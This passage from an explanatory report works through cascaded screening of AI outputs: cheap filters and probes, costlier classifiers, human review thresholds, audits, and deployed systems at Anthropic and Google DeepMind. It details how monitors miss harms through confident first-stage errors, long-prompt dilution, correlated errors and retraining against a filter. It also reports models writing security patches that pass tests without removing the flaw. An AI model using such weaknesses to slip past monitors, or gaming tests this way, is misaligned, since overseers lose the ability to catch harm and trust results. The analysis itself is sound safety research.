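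Suppose a model produces a million outputs, 1,000 of them harmful. A filter that uses little compute runs on all of them and flags 95% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones. A second check, which uses more compute per output, runs only on the flagged outputs. It confirms the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
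| All outputs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the filter | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 855 | 200 | 81% |

The odds that an output is harmful start at 1 to 999. A flag from the filter multiplies them by 95, and confirmation by the second check multiplies them by another 45. If a human review takes ten minutes, reviewing everything the filter flags would take about 1,800 hours, while reviewing only the confirmed flags takes 176. The filter also saves compute. Without it, the second check would have to run on a million outputs instead of 10,940, and 96% of the outputs it flagged would be harmless.

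But 145 harmful outputs still get through. The filter missed 50 of them and the second check cleared the other 95.

The 81% figure also assumes that the second check's 2% false-positive rate was measured on outputs the filter had already flagged. Checks often make the same mistakes, so the second check may well confirm harmless outputs that the filter wrongly flagged. If it confirmed 20% of those outputs instead of 2%, only 30% of the confirmed flags would be real.

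### How the cost of a miss sets the thresholds

The earlier rule for sending a candidate to a resource-intensive check applies here too. If missing a harmful output is as bad as using up M human reviews, and reviewers are always right, an output is worth reviewing when its chance of being harmful is greater than 1/M.

With M at 1,000, that threshold is 0.1%, equal to the base rate, so reviewing random outputs would break even before any screening. After screening, the chance of harm is 81% for confirmed flags, about 1% for outputs that the second check cleared, and 0.005% for outputs that the filter never flagged. Reviewers should then read only the first two groups.

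Loosening a threshold can catch more harmful outputs with fewer reviews than reading every output in a group. The table shows four changes to the example, each made separately. The error rates for the looser thresholds are invented.

| Change | Extra harmful outputs caught | Extra human reviews | Reviews per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second check catches 98%, with 10% false alarms | 76 | 875 | 12 |
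| Filter catches 99%, with 5% false alarms | 36 | 835 | 23 |
| People review everything the second check cleared | 95 | 9,885 | 104 |
| People review everything the filter did not flag | 50 | 989,060 | 19,781 |

The last column also gives the smallest M at which each change is worthwhile. If a miss is as bad as 50 extra reviews, both thresholds should be looser, but people shouldn't read what the second check clears. Loosening the filter also takes 40,000 more calls to the second check, or 1,111 per extra catch. If a call counts as 1% of a review, including these calls raises the break-even M for that row from 23 to 34.

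Harmful outputs vary in severity, so a review queue should rank outputs by the probability of harm times its severity. An output with a 1% chance of causing harm worth 10,000 reviews to prevent ranks above one with a 90% chance of causing harm worth 50.

### When random audits are worth their share

To discover that the filter misses 50 harmful outputs, the operator needs someone to read unflagged outputs. This is slow because a reviewer reads almost 20,000 of them for each harmful one. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged outputs is too small to show that the filter works well. Even if it finds no harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is 0.3%, which still allows for nearly 3,000 missed outputs in the full million.

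A filter that escalates only doubtful cases can miss most of the harmful inputs in an unfamiliar dataset. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a lightweight first stage on an unfamiliar set of 3,196 malicious inputs. The first stage labelled 2,307 of them (72%) harmless, so confidently that they never reached the second stage. The second stage did very well when it was given the whole set. Escalating more of the doubtful cases recovered only 397 of the 2,307, because the first stage was confident in most of its mistakes.

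Suppose the million outputs are a month's traffic, and each month there is a 2% chance that a change in users' habits cuts the filter's catch rate from 95% to 28%. About 600 more harmful outputs would then get through every month. An audit of 3,000 unflagged outputs would find at least one harmful output 89% of the time, compared with 14% when the filter is working normally. On average, the audit prevents 2% × 89% × 605, or about 11, harmful outputs for each month that the fault would otherwise have lasted. If reviewers instead checked 3,000 outputs that the second check had cleared, they would catch 29 harmful ones. So the audit is the better use of their time if such a fault would otherwise go unnoticed for about three months or longer.

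The result depends on guesses about how often filters fail and how soon anyone would otherwise notice. Still, it suggests a reasonable order of work, in which reviewers check the confirmed flags first and then keep some capacity for audits, even though other outputs are more likely to be harmful than the audited ones.

Running the second check on the audit sample and reviewing only what it flags cuts the reviews needed per harmful output found from about 20,000 to 440, but the audit then can't detect anything that both checks miss. Testing the filter on stored examples of known harm takes even less reviewer time, but it covers only the kinds of harm already collected.

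### Two deployed cascades

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes internally as it writes, so it needs almost no extra compute. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

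The probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier that Anthropic trained from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and refuses if the combined score is too high. The table compares this design with three earlier ones. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to forbidden questions, and a method counts as a serious failure if it worked on more than five of the eight target questions.

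| Design | Relative compute | Serious failures per million test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

A simple formula explains most of the compute saving in the last row. If the first stage uses compute a per output, the second uses b, and the first escalates a share e, the system uses a + eb per output on average. In the third design, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.43b. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, despite using less compute per output, because it read everything. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% brings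 the total down to 0.055b, the eightfold reduction the paper reports. *Exstill* (2026), which summarises how several developers screen their traffic, puts the current overhead at roughly 1% of compute, down from 23.7% for Anthropic's first version.

The newest design clearly saves compute, but the evidence that it is also safer is weaker. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the newest design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so chance could explain the difference. The designs also faced different testers and partly different questions. The figures give no sign that the newest design is less safe.

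The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 queries in a million. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of those were harmful. If ten in a million were harmful, only 2% of the refusals would be correct even if the system caught all ten. That could be acceptable for refusals, because a user loses little when one is mistaken, but a queue with so many false alarms would be unworkable for human reviewers.

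Google DeepMind's system looks for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model prompted as a judge.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Chosen probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
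| Short harmful prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |

The averaging probe does passably on short prompts but misses almost every harmful request in very long ones, because averaging dilutes the few words that indicate harm among hundreds of thousands of others. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed this failure. The chosen probe scores a prompt by its most suspicious stretch of text, which largely solves the problem.

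The cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the other prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues report a lower overall error than Flash achieves alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade does about as well as Flash with far less compute. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed.

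With a base rate of one harmful prompt in 1,000, the rates for ordinary short prompts would make 12% of the probe's flags real, and 23% of Flash's. To choose a threshold, the team gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of misses. This might look like indifference to misses, but the weights apply to error rates, and there are far more harmless prompts to get wrong. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs M, the average cost per prompt is

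pM × (miss rate) + (1 − p) × (false alarm rate).

With a weighting of ten to one, a miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms when the base rate is one in 1,000, and as much as about 10,000 when it is one in 100,000.

### Review capacity that compute cannot buy

The thresholds above assumed that anyone willing to pay for another review could have one. Often qualified reviewers are scarce, and the number of reviews is fixed. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 outputs from the worked example. A random sample of the filter's flags would include 87 harmful outputs, while a sample of the flags that the second check confirmed would include 811. Without the second check, reviewers would have to read over 9,300 outputs to find that many.

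If the checks make independent mistakes, a third check with the same error rates would raise the share of flagged outputs that are harmful to 99.5%. But it would pass only 774 outputs to reviewers, 770 of them harmful, compared with 811 harmful outputs under two checks. The third check would discard harmful outputs that reviewers had time to examine. Automated checking should therefore shorten the queue only to what reviewers can handle.

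Software security now has a queue far longer than its reviewers can handle. Anthropic uses its models to look for security flaws in open-source software, partly through a programme called Project Glasswing, and reports them to maintainers, the people who look after the software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and these were the figures on November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
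| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

These stages don't form a simple funnel, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside review.

A separate public ledger shows fewer fixes than the dashboard's 629. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger's 7,349 entries by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The ledger's count may be lower because it reveals a flaw's details only after a waiting period. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that neither count includes flaws that companies in the programme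 find and quietly fix in their own products. Patches also take time, so both figures understate how many of these reports will eventually lead to a fix.

The delay before review is clearer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the number of reviewed findings on August 26 as 5,008, so the outside firms reviewed about 20 a day between then and November 2. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of candidates grew by 11,813 over nearly the same period, or about 215 a day. Even if the models found nothing more, the firms would need about four years at 20 reviews a day to review the candidates that nobody has yet reviewed or reported.

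Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the project as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The new service sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the work of reviewing those reports from Anthropic to the maintainers. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 such reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

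That is far from the dashboard's 94.2% validity rate. The dashboard counts a finding as valid if an outside firm confirms the bug, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. One heavily examined project is also a poor sample. But new reviews alone can't explain the rise to 94.2% from late August, when the firms had confirmed 4,576 of 5,008 findings, or 91.4%. If they had confirmed every finding they reviewed after that, the total would have reached only 93.2%, so some earlier verdicts or the way of counting them must have changed.

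With reviewers this far behind, finding more candidates mostly adds to the backlog. Compute would do more good merging duplicates, reproducing each bug automatically and putting the most dangerous ones first. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first, and ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November.

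The Erdős project, which went from 700 problems to 13 answers that addressed the intended question, met the same limit on a smaller scale. Feng and colleagues report that checking the mathematics took less time than finding out whether a solution already existed and whether the question was the one Erdős meant. The count of new solutions found by the AI alone fell from nine to five during this stage, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* now credits the study with four. A formal proof checker would not have helped with either question. It also doesn't help people learn anything from a proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom write that the work of understanding the solutions in their own, fully machine-checked study "has only begun".

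### How the cost of checking limits discovery

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) presents a theory of systems that generate candidates, keep those a verifier accepts, and retrain on the kept set. As such a system uses up the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer while wrong candidates stay as common. A false acceptance rate that was once harmless can then fill the kept set with errors.

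Let n be the share of candidates that are correct and new, and w the share that are wrong. If each discovery is rare, a round of generation adds new correct results in proportion to tn and wrong ones in proportion to fw. To keep the wrong share of what it adds below b, the system needs

f ≤ t × (n/w) × b/(1 − b).

With t at 90% and b at 10%, this is a tenth of n/w. In the table, w is 95% throughout, and repeats of old discoveries make up the rest. The table uses the running example's verifier, with independent checks that must all accept.

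| New correct candidates | Highest safe f, with t at 90% | Checks needed per candidate | New discoveries per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53% | 3 | 21 |
| 0.5% | 0.053% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.05% | 0.0053% | 5 | 0.13 |

Each tenfold fall in the supply of new results cuts discoveries by a factor of about 12.5. Most of the loss comes from the rarity itself, and the rest from the extra check, which takes compute away from generation and rejects some correct candidates.

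An expensive check sets a tighter limit. If generating a candidate uses 1 unit of the budget and checking it uses c, a budget of B covers B/(1 + c) candidates and yields about Btn/(1 + c) discoveries. With c at 100, as it might be for an expert reader, halving the budget needed to generate each candidate would increase discoveries by 0.5%, while halving the budget needed to check each one would increase them by 98%. If the experts can read only K candidates per round, the system can add at most Ktn discoveries in that round, however many candidates it generates. Screening helps so much because it can raise n for the candidates the experts read.

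Repeated discoveries further increase the compute needed for generation. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that the chance of finding the jth easiest discovery falls as j^(−α), for some α above 1. The number of candidates needed to find D different discoveries then grows in proportion to D^α. If α is 1.5, finding twice as many discoveries takes 2.8 times as many candidates, because more and more of the correct candidates repeat earlier discoveries.

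The theory also distinguishes three ways people can help: steering the generator towards promising areas, accepting correct results that the automatic verifier would have rejected, and proposing candidates themselves. The gains multiply. If t, the share of correct results accepted, is already 90%, better acceptance can add at most 11% more discoveries, while steering that makes new results ten times as common gives ten times as many. This comparison counts only correct results, so it omits the reduction in false acceptances from human checking.

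NOVA is purely theoretical and lists correlated errors and delays among the things it leaves out. New results in a real field may not become scarcer as smoothly as the formula assumes, since one new idea can lead to many others. The condition on f is more general, because it is only Bayes' rule applied to new results instead of all correct ones.

### Selection pressure on a fixed verifier

The precision ceiling is based on constant verifier error rates. Those rates may change if the system uses the verifier's verdicts to choose or train its generator, because doing so favours outputs the verifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

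In the modified running example, 5% of wrong candidates pass every check. Suppose the developer retrains the generator after each round so that it produces each kind of candidate in the proportion in which the verifier accepted it.

| Rounds of retraining | Correct | Wrong but always accepted | Other wrong candidates | Share the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
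| 1 | 32% | 34% | 34% | 65% |
| 2 | 45% | 52% | 3% | 93% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 97% |
| 20 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 99% |

The first two rounds help a lot because they remove ordinary errors. After that, the generator gets steadily worse because the verifier accepts persuasive wrong candidates slightly more often than correct ones. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the generator was still improving.

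Real training does not follow acceptance rates so exactly, but NOVA describes the same effect in a more general model. Its partial remedy is to keep pulling the generator back towards a fixed starting distribution, which limits how far errors can spread but doesn't remove the ones already in the collection.

The same thing can happen to a filter for harmful outputs. Suppose the 5% that the filter misses are always of the same kind, and the developer retrains the model on outputs that the filter did not flag. Harmful outputs would fall from 1,000 in a million to about 50, but the filter would catch none of those that remained, so the 95% catch rate measured before retraining would no longer apply.

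There is some direct evidence that generators produce answers that pass a check without solving the intended problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models repair six serious security flaws. The repairs often passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Similarly, most of the technically correct answers in the Erdős project solved an unintended and often much easier version of the question. Neither study varied the number of candidates, so neither shows how fast the problem grows with more attempts.

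One response is to add a new kind of check that played no part in selecting the candidates. After two rounds in the table, 43% of the candidates that pass the old verifier are correct. Among those that also pass an independent check with the running example's error rates, 87% would be correct. Independent checks are hard to find because language-model judges share so many errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two classifiers did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more harmful exchanges than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the result, which slightly overstates the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well. A new check also loses its independence once developers train against it.

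Another option is to keep an audit out of selection and use it only to measure. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set. On separate test data, the chosen probe was usually only slightly better than a typical one, with a median gain of 0.003, compared with a gain of 0.039 from changing the probe's design. Often another of the 100 would have done much better on the test data. Selection had mostly found the probe that best suited the validation set, which only the held-out test data could reveal. In the retraining example, after ten rounds, an audit of 100 accepted candidates would find only about 25 correct, even though the verifier was accepting 97% of all candidates. An audit reveals the problem but doesn't fix it, and if a developer keeps adjusting the system until the audit looks good,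 the audit becomes part of the selection.

The simplest response is to limit N, or the number of retraining rounds. In the table, stopping after two rounds gives the best generator. The earlier results of Stroebl and colleagues on thin test suites, and of Montgomery and colleagues on picking the highest-scoring solution, also support a limit. But a limit gives up the correct candidates that later draws would have found, and it prevents no errors when the verifier is a proof checker that accepts no false proofs. The right limit therefore depends on how correct the highest-scoring candidates are at a given N, which has to be measured with a held-out audit.
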